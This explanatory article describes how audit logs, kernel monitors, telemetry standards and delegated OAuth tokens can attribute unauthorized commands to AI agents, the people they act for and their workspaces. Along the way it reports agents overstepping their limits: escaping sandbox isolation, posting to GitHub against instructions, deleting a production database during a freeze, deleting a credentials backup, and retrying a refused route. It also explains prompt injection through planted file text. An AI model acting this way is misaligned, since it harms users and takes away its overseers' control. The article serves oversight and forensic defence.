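# Audit logs and provenance traces for unauthorized commands by AI agents

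## What an agent workspace is and what its records show

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action and sees the result until it has an answer or gives up. Many agents act by running shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer, and they also edit files and call outside services. Companies give agents to their staff, and AI developers run thousands of them in training and testing. Sometimes an agent runs a command that nobody permitted, and someone has to work out which agent ran it, in whose environment and on what instructions. The main evidence is whatever the computers involved recorded at the time. The problem drew wide attention after July 2026, when models being tested at OpenAI got past the controls that isolated them from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models compromised parts of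 OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### From a request to an effect

A language model only produces text. A separate program, the harness, passes instructions to the model, carries out the actions specified in the model's output and returns the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Its example includes the command `cat README.md`, which prints the contents of a text file and changes nothing.

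An employee asks the agent to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. A scheduler, a program that launches jobs at set times, could also start this work with nobody at the keyboard. The harness combines the request with standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of what the agent may access and the name of the current folder, then sends the result to the model over the network. The model replies with a tool call, a short structured message that contains an identifier and names the tool (`shell`), the command (`cat README.md`) and the folder to run it in. At this point, nothing has happened to the employee's files. The harness checks the call against its permission settings and hands the command to the operating system, which starts a process that opens the file and prints its contents. The harness then appends the output to the conversation under the same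 identifier and sends the longer conversation back to the model.

Even this command causes the README's text to leave the employee's machine over the network, because the harness includes it in the next request to the model. A command that publishes code or queries a database would reach another service directly, and that service might keep its own record. A run is one continuous execution of an agent on one task. The transcript is the harness's record of a run, containing the instructions, the model's output, the tool calls and their results.

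Other products work similarly. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) describes a single reference architecture for coding-agent harnesses, centred on this loop, although the number of tools ranges from 4 in OpenHands CLI to 34 in Gemini CLI. The differences between products affect the records more than the loop. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) passes each command, such as `cat README.md`, to a shell program that runs it, and returns the output, any error messages and a number that indicates success or failure. It does not track which files the command touched. The file's name is in the command `cat README.md`, but when an agent runs a clean-up script, the transcript may contain the script's name and nothing about what the script deleted. A log of shell commands also misses the agents' built-in tools for reading and editing files, because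 these never pass through the shell. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore had to record agents through two channels at once in *Overeager Coding Agents*.

### Whose workspace it is

A workspace is the set of files, credentials and computing resources that an organization assigns to one user, project or run, and in which an agent acts. Vendors use the word more narrowly and in different senses. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* uses it to mean the current folder plus the machine's temporary directories, but elsewhere OpenAI uses it for a company's whole ChatGPT account. An investigator who finds a "workspace ID" in a log should check which of these it identifies before relying on it.

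The most familiar agent workspace is an employee's coding environment. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the one OpenAI uses. Codex works inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits where it can write and whether it can reach the network. An approval policy determines when it must stop and ask, and administrators set requirements that users cannot override. The employee is therefore responsible for the task and for approvals, and the administrators are responsible for the limits. In practice this division is less clear, partly because the sandbox covers less than people may assume. According to Bolin, Codex sandboxes its own shell tool, but tools from outside servers have to enforce their own restrictions.

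In a reinforcement learning run, a developer sets a model large numbers of tasks, scores its attempts and adjusts it towards whatever scored well. No employee types the individual requests. A program creates a workspace for an attempt and typically discards it afterwards. It makes sense to hold the owner of the training run responsible, together with whoever built the task and its environment, but a log of the attempt is more likely to contain a job number than a name. If the workspace is gone, the only surviving evidence is what the system copied out of it beforehand.

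An evaluation looks similar from the inside, but the evaluators want to observe the model and may deliberately leave forbidden actions possible. *SABER* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, runs the harness on the host computer and the agent's commands in a container (a walled-off environment on the same machine) with no network connection. The request to the model therefore comes from the host, while the process that runs `cat README.md` starts in the container, and a full account needs records from both. The evaluators are responsible for the tasks and the isolation. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark whose sandbox deliberately does not block the forbidden action, because the experiment tests whether the agent will refrain. In such a workspace, a command's success does not indicate whether anyone allowed it.

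### What makes a command unauthorized

A command is unauthorized if it falls outside what the responsible person or a written policy permitted for that run, whether or not the system let it execute. It can exceed a technical permission, violate a written policy or go outside the scope of the task, and often does more than one of these.

Technical permissions are the limits that machines enforce, such as file access rights and network rules. If an agent tries `cat README.md` in a folder that its account cannot read, the operating system refuses, but the attempt still counts as an unauthorized command. A command that succeeds can also be unauthorized, because enforcement has gaps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was working on a public benchmark and had been told to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat system.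 The benchmark's own instructions ask for results on the public site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way past the sandbox's restrictions and posted there, although the people who configured the sandbox had meant to block the upload.

A written policy can forbid actions that the system does not block. A common example is a freeze on changes to a live system. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) recounts that Replit's coding agent ran destructive commands despite an explicit freeze. The company founder who was using it reported that "it deleted our production database without permission", so its credentials evidently allowed the deletion. Policy also applies to the person who gives the task. *MobileGrail* (2026), which covers agents that operate phones, classes a harassing message as unsafe even when the user has dictated both the text and the recipient.

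The scope of the task is the hardest boundary to pin down, since it usually exists only as a sentence or two of ordinary language. Qu and colleagues gave four agent products a casual request to tidy a folder of five files. Two files were trash, two belonged to the project, and one was an old backup that held the only copy of the credentials for a production system. Three of the four products deleted the backup. The user had asked for deletions and the file system allowed them, so neither the type of command nor the access rights would have revealed a problem. Their definition of such an "overeager" action is precise:

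$$\text{Overeager}(op) \iff op \notin A \;\land\; \left(\Delta\Sigma^{\text{write}}_{op} \neq \emptyset \;\lor\; \Delta\Sigma^{\text{read}}_{op} \cap R_{\text{sensitive}} \neq \emptyset\right)$$

Here $A$ is the set of actions that the request authorizes, explicitly or by implication. The action $op$ counts if it is outside $A$ and either changes something ($\Delta\Sigma^{\text{write}}$) or reads from a place on a prepared list of sensitive locations, such as the folder that holds a user's login keys. An unauthorized `cat README.md` would not count, and neither would a deletion that the system blocked.

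That works for scoring a benchmark, but an investigator needs a broader record. An agent can exceed the scope of its task just by reading, without touching anything on a list. The experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) includes an agent that reads its user's bank activity, unasked, while helping with a trip budget. Blocked attempts matter as well. The Indian Express describes an OpenAI agent, assigned to summarize public data on medical spending, that was refused on one route into an Australian government website and tried another. A log of only the successful commands would omit the refusal, which was the first sign of trouble.

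Measured rates suggest that agents often exceed their scope when the situation invites it. Zhang and colleagues write each test task as a contract that specifies the user's instruction, the criteria for completing it, and the actions that lie outside it. They hold that being able to delete files does not give an agent permission to delete them. They ran 286 tasks with four models in three harnesses, at two settings for how much the model reasons, and agents took an out-of-bounds action in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. On matched tasks, the rate was similar whether the action would do direct harm (17.9%) or not (20.8%). The tasks are based on 44 real cases in which an agent had already overstepped, so the 19.2% rate applies to situations that invite overstepping and is a poor guide to how often it happens in ordinary use. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) draws on users' own reports of failures. Among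 those failures, actions outside the intended scope account for 7.5%, failures to ask before a consequential step for 4.2%, and deliberate circumvention of security controls for 1.3%.

An explicit statement of what the user consented to helps keep an agent within that boundary. When Qu and colleagues removed the statement from the prompt and changed nothing else, the rate of overeager runs in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. The statement also gives an investigator something to compare the command with months later, though the experiment did not test this use. Chetan Arora of Monash University told The Indian Express that a live monitoring system "can only be as good as the boundary it checks against".

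### Log, trace and conclusion

Suppose that a week later someone wants to know who read that README. They would first check the audit log, which an organization keeps so that it can examine security-relevant events later. *Audit log*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as a chronological record of system activities, including accesses and operations in a given period. The relevant line might contain a time, an account name, the process `cat` and the path of the file.

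A provenance trace is a set of linked records that connect an action to the inputs, processes, identities and instructions that preceded it. For the README, it would lead from the `cat` process to the harness that started it, then through the tool call's identifier to the model's output, and from there to the employee's request for a diagram. NIST's definition of an *audit trail* partly overlaps with this, since it requires enough records to reconstruct the activities "surrounding or leading to" an event. Many people use "audit log" and "audit trail" interchangeably, which hides the difference. Proposals for agents include more than either term has traditionally implied. The governance framework *AGENTSAFE* (2025) specifies a graph that joins prompts, plans, tool calls, intermediate reasoning and outcomes. PROV-AGENT, one of several such efforts that *Operational Identity* (2026) surveys,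 extends an existing web standard for provenance to prompts, responses and interactions between agents.

OpenAI uses both kinds of record for its own staff's agents. Security software on a laptop raises an alert because a process started or a file changed. Codex's logs show the user's request, the approvals and the tool results from around that time, so the security team can tell expected behaviour from an honest mistake or something worse.

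Attribution means inferring from logs and traces which workspace, agent or person was the source of an action. The inference can be wrong, because the log line for `cat README.md` could look the same if the employee had typed the command by hand. *SARC* (2026), another governance framework, divides attribution into separate questions: who requested the action, which agent planned it, which agent executed it, with what tool and under whose authority. When one agent hands work to another, a trace that records the second agent's part only as "the agent decided X" omits most of the answers.

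### What agents change

Audit trails come from bookkeeping as well as computing. An auditor traces a figure in the accounts back through the ledger to an invoice. The *audit trail* entry in the glossary of ATIS, a North American telecommunications standards body, still lists records of accounting operations alongside records of completed and attempted access to a system. Computer logs inherited the convenient approximation that one account stands for one person, who acts at typing speed. AI agents fit this approximation poorly in several ways.

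Bolin estimates that a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. One employee with a few agents can therefore generate more commands in a morning than anyone will read.

An agent that works for an employee often uses the employee's own login. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) observes that services then often log the agent's calls in a form indistinguishable from the employee's. In a chain of several agents, every call may carry a valid identity even though no record connects the last call to a task that a human authorized. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this the attribution gap and cites a survey in which only 28% of organizations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. It infers that, if the survey is representative, about three-quarters of deployments lack accountability. That inference is too strong,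 because an organization that can trace actions in most of its environments also falls outside the 28%.

The last change, which has no real counterpart in bookkeeping, is that instructions can arrive inside data. When the harness returns the contents of the README, they enter the same stream of text as the employee's request. The harness labels them as tool output but relies on the model to respect the label. If someone has planted a sentence in the file telling the reader to send the project's files to an outside address, the model may act on it. Text written into material that an agent reads so that the model will treat it as an instruction is called prompt injection. *MobileGrail* uses a hotel booking to distinguish using such material as information from obeying it. An agent filling in a calendar event may take the hotel's address from the booking confirmation, because the user's request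 left that detail open. But the confirmation has no authority to tell the agent to forward the itinerary to a stranger.

Planted text is only one cause of unauthorized commands. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5% of runs) than under malicious ones (17.6%), and the benchmark instructions that led OpenAI's model to post on GitHub were not malicious. But injection makes the evidence harder to interpret, because the log would show the same employee account, agent process and command as if the employee had asked for the action. The sentence that prompted the command is in the output of an earlier, harmless `cat README.md`, and an investigator can find it only if the harness kept that output.

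## What to record about each command, and at which layer

A command can leave a record in four places. The transcript should include tool output, the operating system can log the processes the command starts, a proxy or firewall can log the traffic that leaves the machine, and the outside service can log the request it received.

### One upload, four records

Suppose an employee asks an agent to publish a project's documentation. The project already contains a script, `publish.sh`, which packs the `docs` and `notes` folders into an archive and uploads it to a file-hosting service. The `notes` folder now holds a list of customers. The agent runs the script without opening it. The records below are invented, and real products name and arrange their fields differently.

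The harness transcript:

```
time      10:14:02.31
run       r-4471
call      call_83
tool      shell
folder    /work/site
command   ./publish.sh
result    exit code 0, "Published." (10:14:05.12)
```

The operating system's process records, in which 9004 is the harness:

```
time         host   process  parent  event
10:14:02.36  ws-12  9120     9004    start    bash ./publish.sh
10:14:02.41  ws-12  9121     9120    start    tar (packs docs, notes)
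10:14:02.43  ws-12  9121     9120    read     notes/customers.csv
10:14:03.12  ws-12  9122     9120    start    curl (sends site.tgz)
10:14:03.15  ws-12  9122     9120    connect  proxy, from port 51544
```

The proxy log:

```
time              10:14:03.15
source            ws-12, port 51544
outgoing address  203.0.113.20
destination       files.example.com
bytes sent        49,870
decision          allowed
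```

The file-hosting service's log:

```
time          10:14:03.60
request       req-b81f
account       docs-upload
from address  203.0.113.20
action        create site.tgz
size          48,213 bytes
outcome       success
```

The transcript doesn't mention the customer list or the programs that packed and sent the files, `tar` and `curl`. Someone with only the transcript would conclude that the agent published some documentation. The process records show the customer list but not the employee's request, and only the service's log confirms that the upload took effect.

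| Records | Fields that join them | What would make the join firmer |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript and process records | Command text, time | Host `ws-12` and process number 9120 in the transcript |
| Process records and proxy log | Host, port 51544, time | Synchronized clocks, since machines reuse port numbers |
| Proxy log and service log | Outgoing address, destination, time, approximate size | The service's request number, `req-b81f`, in the proxy log |

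The two sizes differ because encryption and request headers add to the traffic. A correlation identifier, a value copied into the records of several systems, would make much of this matching unnecessary. The harness could put `call_83` into an environment variable, a named setting that new processes inherit, and the process logger could copy it from there. But `curl` would not send the value to the service unless someone changed the script, and any program can overwrite the variable, so the process numbers and ports are still worth keeping as a check.

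### What each layer covers

Of the four layers, only the transcript holds the request and the model's output, which are needed to explain why a command ran. What else it holds depends on the harness's developers. *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026) notes that applications usually call models through a few standard interfaces, but tool calls have no standard interface, so its tracing software has to wrap them separately for each agent framework. Yu (2026), in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, finds that frameworks apply logging inconsistently and proposes a reusable pattern that writes one entry before each action, another after it and another if it fails, and links them to the request that triggered the action. Without the first entry, a command that crashed the harness would leave no record in the transcript. However, Yu's sample code stores the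 function's name without its arguments, so for a shell tool it would record only that some command ran.

The agent writes the commands in the transcript. It may also be able to edit the transcript afterwards, if the harness saves it under the same account that runs the agent's commands.

On Linux, process records come from the kernel, the core of the operating system. Its built-in audit subsystem reports chosen events, such as program starts and file accesses, to a logging program. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) notes that copying so many events out of the kernel has been known to cause slowdowns, and that later systems also had to deal with lost events. eBPF, a newer mechanism, lets an administrator load small programs into the kernel that run whenever a chosen event occurs. The kernel checks each program before accepting it. These programs can discard irrelevant events before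 they are copied out of the kernel.

Agent-Warden is an eBPF monitor that tracks processes and files. In its main test, an agent's script wrote a temporary file and renamed it, and an unrelated program on the same machine later read it. Langfuse, a tracing platform for language-model applications, recorded the agent's own steps but not the later read. Agent-Warden recorded the whole chain in all 30 runs, with each of two storage designs on each of two machines. Cui and colleagues built the scenario to produce this chain, so the result shows that the recording is repeatable but does not estimate how much the monitor would miss in ordinary work. They note that Agent-Warden does not cover network connections or some less common forms of file access, and that its marks on files disappear when the machine restarts. The monitor increased running time by 0.2% to 3.5% in a synthetic workload.

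An agent influences process records through the commands and file names it chooses, but from an ordinary account it should not be able to turn the recording off. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes observation at this boundary as tamper-proof. Cui and colleagues are more careful, assuming that the kernel and the program that loads the monitor are intact and that the agent has not gained kernel-level privileges. Even when the kernel produces a log correctly, the agent may be able to delete the file that stores it, depending on how the organization protects its records.

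Network records are less detailed. A firewall typically logs addresses, ports and byte counts, and a proxy adds the name of the destination. Most traffic is encrypted, so the proxy in the example can show that 49,870 bytes went to `files.example.com` but not what they contained. An organization can make its proxy decrypt the traffic, but the log could then capture any password sent through it. Neither device records a deletion on the local disk. The agent picks the destination and the content, but it cannot alter a log on a separate machine that it has no access to. The proxy's log is complete only if traffic cannot bypass the proxy.

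*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) extends the idea of a proxy to all of an application's policy-relevant interactions. In its design, agents reach tools, data and one another through a layer that checks each interaction against a policy and produces an audit event. Such a layer would have access to tool names as well as destinations. It would still record `publish.sh` as a single call unless the script's own traffic also passed through it.

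The service's log is usually the best evidence of what actually changed. It records the account, the object and the outcome, but nothing about the run or the local processes. If the account is a shared credential, it does not identify one agent. Altering the log normally requires administrative rights on the service, which an agent's credentials should not include. The organization that runs the agent often has no control over the log either, because another company decides what to record and how long to keep it.

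### Joining model traffic to kernel events

Because the transcript explains a command and the kernel records its effects, several groups have built tools that capture both at once. AgentSight attaches eBPF probes to the encryption and decryption functions in common software libraries, so it can copy the harness's requests to the model just before encryption and the replies just after decryption, without changing the harness. Other probes report when the harness and its descendant processes start programs, open files or make network connections.

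A separate program then links each model reply to the events that followed. It uses the process tree, a time window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the reply, and matches between the reply's text and the arguments of later system events. In the upload example, the text `./publish.sh` would link the model's reply to process 9120. `curl` started about 0.8 seconds after the call, outside the window, and its name never appeared in the reply, so only the process tree would connect it. A second language model then reads the linked trace and checks whether the actions fit the stated goal. Zheng and colleagues tested this with an instruction planted in a web page, which led an agent to send out a system file during a software build. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model flagged the sequence as an attack.

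Process ancestry can't link an effect to an agent when the effect comes from a process that the agent did not start. For example, an agent might create a scheduled task that the operating system runs an hour after the agent exits. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) handles this case with labels held in the kernel. It numbers each new prompt sent to the model and labels the sending process with that number. Child processes inherit the label. If a labelled process writes a file, the file also gets the label and passes it to any process that later opens it. Network connections carry labels in a similar way. Each new prompt starts a new label, with a pointer to the old one if the two are related, because otherwise the labels would soon spread to everything on the machine.

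Bao and colleagues demonstrated the method on two staged attacks, one through a delayed task and one through an instruction file that a later session read. In both, AgentLoupe traced the effect back to the model interaction that caused it. They have not measured how often the labels create false links or miss true ones, and two cases are too few to estimate either rate.

Both groups timed the same three kinds of task with Claude Code. Bao and colleagues also ran AgentSight on their own machine:

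| Task | AgentSight, measured by Zheng and colleagues | AgentSight, measured by Bao and colleagues | AgentLoupe, measured by Bao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

These percentages are imprecise. Zheng and colleagues ran each task three times, and Bao and colleagues ran each five times. The 4.9% corresponds to 1.1 seconds on a task of about 23 seconds, a difference that one slow reply from the model could easily produce. Compilation even ran 0.1% faster under AgentLoupe with its labels switched off than with no monitoring. AgentSight appears to slow tasks by a few percent, and AgentLoupe by somewhat more. Neither group reports timings for a machine that hosts dozens of agents.

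If the harness runs on one machine and its commands run in a sandbox on another, no single kernel handles both the model traffic and the processes. Even on one machine, a container service may start the agent's commands, so they do not descend from the harness. A filter based on the process tree could then miss them.

### Formats for the records

Records are easier to join if every program uses the same field names. OpenTelemetry is an open project that standardizes how software reports its activity. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start and an end, and linked spans make up a trace. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the field names for a call to a language model. It requires the type of operation and the provider, calls for the requested model and a conversation identifier when available, and recommends token counts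 (a measure of text length).

By default, a span omits the text of prompts, replies, standing instructions and tool definitions. For the upload, it would show which model the harness called and how many tokens the call used, but not `./publish.sh`, which was in the model's reply. If an organization turns on message recording, the tool call and its result appear with a shared identifier, like `call_83` in the transcript above. Anyone relying on these conventions for investigations should first check that message recording is on.

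OpenTelemetry's conventions have the status "Development", so they can still change. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the provider field. OpenTelemetry also tells developers of existing software to keep producing the fields from version 1.36 or earlier by default. Two agents in the same company may therefore report their provider under different names, and a search through a year of logs has to cover both. Storing the conventions' version number with each record would help. The specification reports no trial of how well the conventions support an investigation.

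PROV, the provenance standard of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), has three basic classes. An entity is a piece of data, an activity is a process that uses or produces data, and an agent is the person or program responsible for an activity. For example, the activity `tar` used the entity `customers.csv` and generated another entity, the archive `site.tgz`. An investigator can follow these links backwards from the archive to its sources, or forwards from the customer list to every place it went.

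Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) add classes for AI agents in *PROV-AGENT*. A tool execution is an activity and links to the model invocation that informed it, which links to the prompt it used and the response it generated. They tried this provenance model on a workflow that mimics metal 3D printing at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Sensors report on each printed layer, a physics simulation scores the options for the next layer, and a language model chooses among them. Each choice affects the next, so one bad decision could spoil many layers. The paper works through five example queries, such as tracing a decision back to the first sensor data, but gives no overhead figures. The software captures the inputs and outputs of tools that a developer has marked in the code. For the upload, it would link `./publish.sh` to the prompt but have no record of `tar` unless someone also supplied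 process records.

Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, argue that records should also store the agent's reasons in fixed fields. They define the computational state after step $k$ as

$$S_k = (M_k, C_k, T_k)$$

where $M_k$ is the message history, $C_k$ the framework's internal values and $T_k$ the tool calls with their results. The reasoning provenance for the same step is

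$$R_k = (I_k, O_k, N_k, P_k)$$

where $I_k$ is the intent behind the action, $O_k$ what the agent concluded from the result, $N_k$ how that conclusion changed its strategy, and $P_k$ the version of the plan it was following. Their proposed format, the Agent Execution Record, stores both the tool calls and $R_k$.

Vispute and Kadam's main argument is that different reasons can produce the same state. Two agents investigating a failed database connection might make identical tool calls to check the program that accepts connections, one because it is working through the system layer by layer and the other because of a code in the error message. Vispute and Kadam accept that the model's output may contain the reason, but argue that software cannot reliably extract it into comparable fields afterwards. This is a good argument when comparing thousands of runs, but a weaker one for a single unauthorized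 command, because an investigator can read the model's output. In either case, the reasons are the agent's own report, and how far to trust them is a separate question.

The paper's design for checking that report is more directly useful for tracing commands. Independent loggers capture calls to tool servers, shell commands and file changes, and write them to a folder that the agent can read but not modify. After the run, a separate program compares these logs with the agent's report and scores how well they match from 0 to 1. The comparison can catch errors like one from the paper's deployment, in which an agent reported searching one region while its tool call named another. The paper presents the check as a design and gives no scores. Its only measurements are estimates that, for an invented ten-step investigation, saved snapshots of the state would take about 560 KB and the Agent Execution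 Record 25 to 130 KB. A full evaluation is planned.

### How much data this produces

Take an organization with 2,000 agents that each make 300 tool calls a day. If a call and its result take 5 KB in the transcript, the daily total is

$$2{,}000 \times 300 \times 5\ \text{KB} = 3\ \text{GB}$$

If each call also sets off 40 process events of 1 KB, the process records come to

$$2{,}000 \times 300 \times 40 \times 1\ \text{KB} = 24\ \text{GB}$$

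Together they total 27 GB a day, or just under 10 TB a year, which fits on one large hard drive. Storage space is therefore a weak reason to keep no records. The 600,000 daily calls average about seven per second, so a timestamp alone is not enough to match a proxy entry to an agent.

The averages hide some expensive cases. If one call in a hundred starts a software build that produces 10,000 process events, those builds alone add 60 GB a day. The transcript can grow even faster, because the harness sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step. A logger that saves each request in full stores the first tool result again and again, and a run of $n$ calls takes up

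$$5 \times \frac{n(n+1)}{2}\ \text{KB}$$

Logging the full chat history with every model call takes 226 MB for a run of 300 calls, instead of 1.5 MB when each message is logged only once. For 2,000 such agents, the total is about 450 GB a day instead of 3 GB. Turning on the OpenTelemetry field for input messages can cause this duplication, because the field holds the chat history sent to the model. Storing each message once and referring to it by an identifier avoids the duplication.

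It makes sense to keep the decisive records in full: requests, approvals, refusals, tool calls with their arguments and output, program starts with their parents, file writes and deletions, and outgoing connections. Most file reads can be summarized. A compiler opens thousands of standard library files, and one line with the program, the folder and a count is usually enough. Reads outside the workspace, or of credentials and personal data, should each have their own entry. In the upload example, the single read of `customers.csv` distinguishes a leak from a routine publication, and a summary of "14 files in /work/site" would have hidden it.

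### Secrets and personal data

The fields worth keeping in full are also the ones most likely to hold secrets. People type passwords into prompts, scripts pass access tokens as arguments, and an agent that prints a configuration file copies its contents into the transcript. OpenTelemetry warns that recorded messages are likely to include personal data, and allows software to filter or shorten them. Tools like AgentSight and AgentLoupe increase the risk because they copy traffic before encryption, and a request to a model provider normally includes the customer's access key. The log folder in Vispute and Kadam's design could also leak secrets, because the agent can read it. If two runs shared that folder, the agent in one run could read a token logged during the other.

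The logger should therefore redact (remove or mask) sensitive values before storing a record. It can replace tokens and passwords with fingerprints calculated with a secret key. The same token always gives the same fingerprint, so an investigator can tell that two runs used it without learning what it is. An ordinary hash (a fingerprint calculated without a key) is unsafe for phone numbers and similar data, because anyone can hash every possible number and compare the results.

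Free text is harder because a filter that strips names and addresses from tool output may also strip the outside address in a planted instruction, and a rule that keeps only the first thousand characters may cut the instruction entirely. One compromise is to keep the full text for a shorter period in a separate encrypted store that only a few investigators can open, while everyone else works with the redacted version. Vispute and Kadam let each deployment choose whether to capture raw data, and they redact individual fields in the records that an organization keeps for longer.

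A log should mark every place where data was truncated or redacted. AgentLoupe caps each captured piece of traffic at roughly 128 KiB and flags those it truncates. A redaction filter can likewise record what kind of value it removed and under which rule. Without that record, an investigator cannot tell whether a tool result contained no outside address or the filter deleted one.

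## Tying each action to a workspace and a person

In the upload example, the file-hosting service checked the credential attached to the request and logged the matching account name, `docs-upload`. The account name therefore shows which credential was used. The organization has to infer who sent the request, and that inference is only as reliable as its knowledge of who could have held the credential.

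*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes four meanings of "identity" for agents. A model's identity is its trained weights, which are the same for every organization running that model. An agent's identity is its configuration, including its standing instructions and tools. A workload's identity is one running process or container on a particular machine. A delegated identity is the authority that an agent has received from a person or organization. Hundreds of runs can use the same model, so its name is little help in tracing the upload. An investigator needs the workload identity to find the workspace and the delegated identity to find the person.

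### Four arrangements

We'll call the employee Dana. Her organization could give the agent access to the file-hosting service in four ways, and each leaves a different identity in the service's log.

| Arrangement | Identity in the log | What an investigator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's own login | `dana` | Dana, or something using her login, sent the request |
| Shared service account | `docs-upload` | One of the account's users sent it |
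| The agent's own credential | `docs-agent` | Something holding this agent's credential sent it, for an unknown person |
| Short-lived token naming both | `dana`, through `docs-agent` | The organization's login server had recently authorized this agent to act for Dana |

Using Dana's own login takes the least work, because the agent gets access to everything she has already signed in to. But the log then doesn't separate the agent's requests from Dana's, so she may be blamed for the agent's mistake or may blame the agent for something she did herself. The transcript and process records can show which of them made a request, if those records still exist.

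Suppose 40 agents share the service account `docs-upload`. The log narrows the search to those 40 and anyone who has copied the key. If they all go through the same proxy, the network address won't distinguish them, although timing and file size may make one run more probable than the rest. The July 2026 intrusion also involved a shared credential, for OpenAI's internal package server. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which 45.6% of organizations ran agents on shared API keys (long-lived secret strings that programs present to a service), while only 21.9% treated agents as identities in their own right.

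If the agent has its own credential, its actions can be distinguished from those of Dana and other agents. The credential does not identify the person who gave the task, unless only one person can use the agent or the harness recorded who asked. It may not identify the run either. If the organization starts 50 copies of `docs-agent` with the same key, the key alone does not show which copy acted.

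### A token that names the agent and the person

The last arrangement usually relies on OAuth, a widely used standard that lets an application access part of someone's account without knowing the password. The application presents a token, a piece of data that an authorization server (here, the organization's login server) has issued and usually signed. *RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines how a program can exchange one token for another. For Dana's upload, the exchange could work as follows.

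1. Dana signs in, and the harness receives a token that represents her.
2. The harness also obtains a token that represents the agent.
3. Before the upload, the harness sends both to the authorization server, Dana's as the `subject_token` and the agent's as the `actor_token`. It adds the name of the file-hosting service and the rights it needs there.
4. The server validates both tokens and checks whether this agent may act for Dana. Her token can include a `may_act` entry that names a permitted actor.
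5. The server issues a new token for this one service.
6. The upload program presents the new token. The service checks it, accepts the file and records both names.

The new token might contain these entries, which the standard calls claims:

```
{
  "iss": "login.example.com",
  "aud": "files.example.com",
  "sub": "dana@example.com",
  "scope": "upload",
  "exp": 1789985940,
  "act": { "sub": "docs-agent" }
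}
```

The `iss` claim identifies the token's issuer, `aud` is the service that should accept the token, and `exp` is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970. The top-level `sub`, or subject, is the person whose authority the agent is using. The `act` claim identifies the actor, the party using that authority.

Token exchange does not guarantee that the log will name both Dana and the agent. The standard makes the `actor_token` optional and lets the authorization server decide whether to name both parties. If the new token names only Dana, the service cannot distinguish the agent from her, which Jones and colleagues call impersonation. With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity. An organization that reports using OAuth for its agents could be doing either, so an investigator should look at an actual token.

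The service also has to copy the `act` claim into its log. Many older services accept only an API key. For these, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes a gateway that reads the full token and exchanges it for the key the service expects. The gateway's log can then contain both names, but the service's log still shows only the key. To connect the two entries, the gateway needs to store the service's request number, such as `req-b81f`, with its own entry.

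Even a complete log entry may not prove who used a token. The standard's own example uses a bearer token, which anyone who obtains it can present without further proof. It lasts 60 seconds, which limits the damage. Short lifetimes also matter because cancelling Dana's original token does not automatically cancel tokens that the harness obtained with it. Jones and colleagues leave that to each implementation.

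The standard also allows a token to represent the user by a pseudonym. This protects Dana's privacy when the service belongs to another company, but her organization must keep the table linking pseudonyms to people for at least as long as anyone might need to investigate. Names can also differ between systems. McGuinness (2026) points out in the draft proposal *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing standards have no consistent way to represent actors across several common kinds of token.

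### Who is giving the agent its tasks

All of this assumes that the person identified in the token is the person who made the request. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that this assumption failed in practice. Over six months, the company's red team (staff who attack its own systems to find weaknesses) assessed agents from interactive coding tools to always-on assistants. The most common failure was a lack of access control. The team found multiple agents that held individual users' credentials and that any authorized user of the internal network could access.

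If Dana's agent were set up like this, a colleague could ask it to fetch a document that only Dana may read, and the service would record Dana. A delegated token wouldn't necessarily help. If the harness always used the token stored from Dana's last sign-in as the `subject_token`, the log entry would be in the correct format, with the agent as the actor, but it would name Dana as the subject instead of the colleague.

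The red team could often extract the credentials as well and use them outside the agent. An investigator would then find log entries under Dana's name with no matching run in the harness's transcripts. That mismatch would be a useful clue if the transcripts were complete.

NVIDIA does not report how many agents it tested or how many it found open, so its finding shows that the problem occurs but gives little indication of how often. It recommends restricting each agent to named users, matching the agent's permissions to those of whoever invokes it, and replacing lasting secrets with narrow, short-lived tokens that the organization revokes when the task ends. For attribution, the harness should also authenticate the sender of every request and store that identity in the transcript. It can then build the `subject_token` from the actual sender.

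Some agents have several legitimate users at once. An agent in a team's chat channel might take an instruction from Dana, a correction from a colleague and an approval from their manager before it runs one command. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* finds that no popular protocol supports agents shared this way. A token with one subject cannot represent all three contributions, so the transcript has to record the author of each message.

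### An identity for each run

Training runs and many evaluations have no individual user to tie a command to, so it is more useful to identify the job and attempt the command came from. Workload identity is designed for this. SPIFFE is a standard for naming running software, and SPIRE issues credentials for those names.

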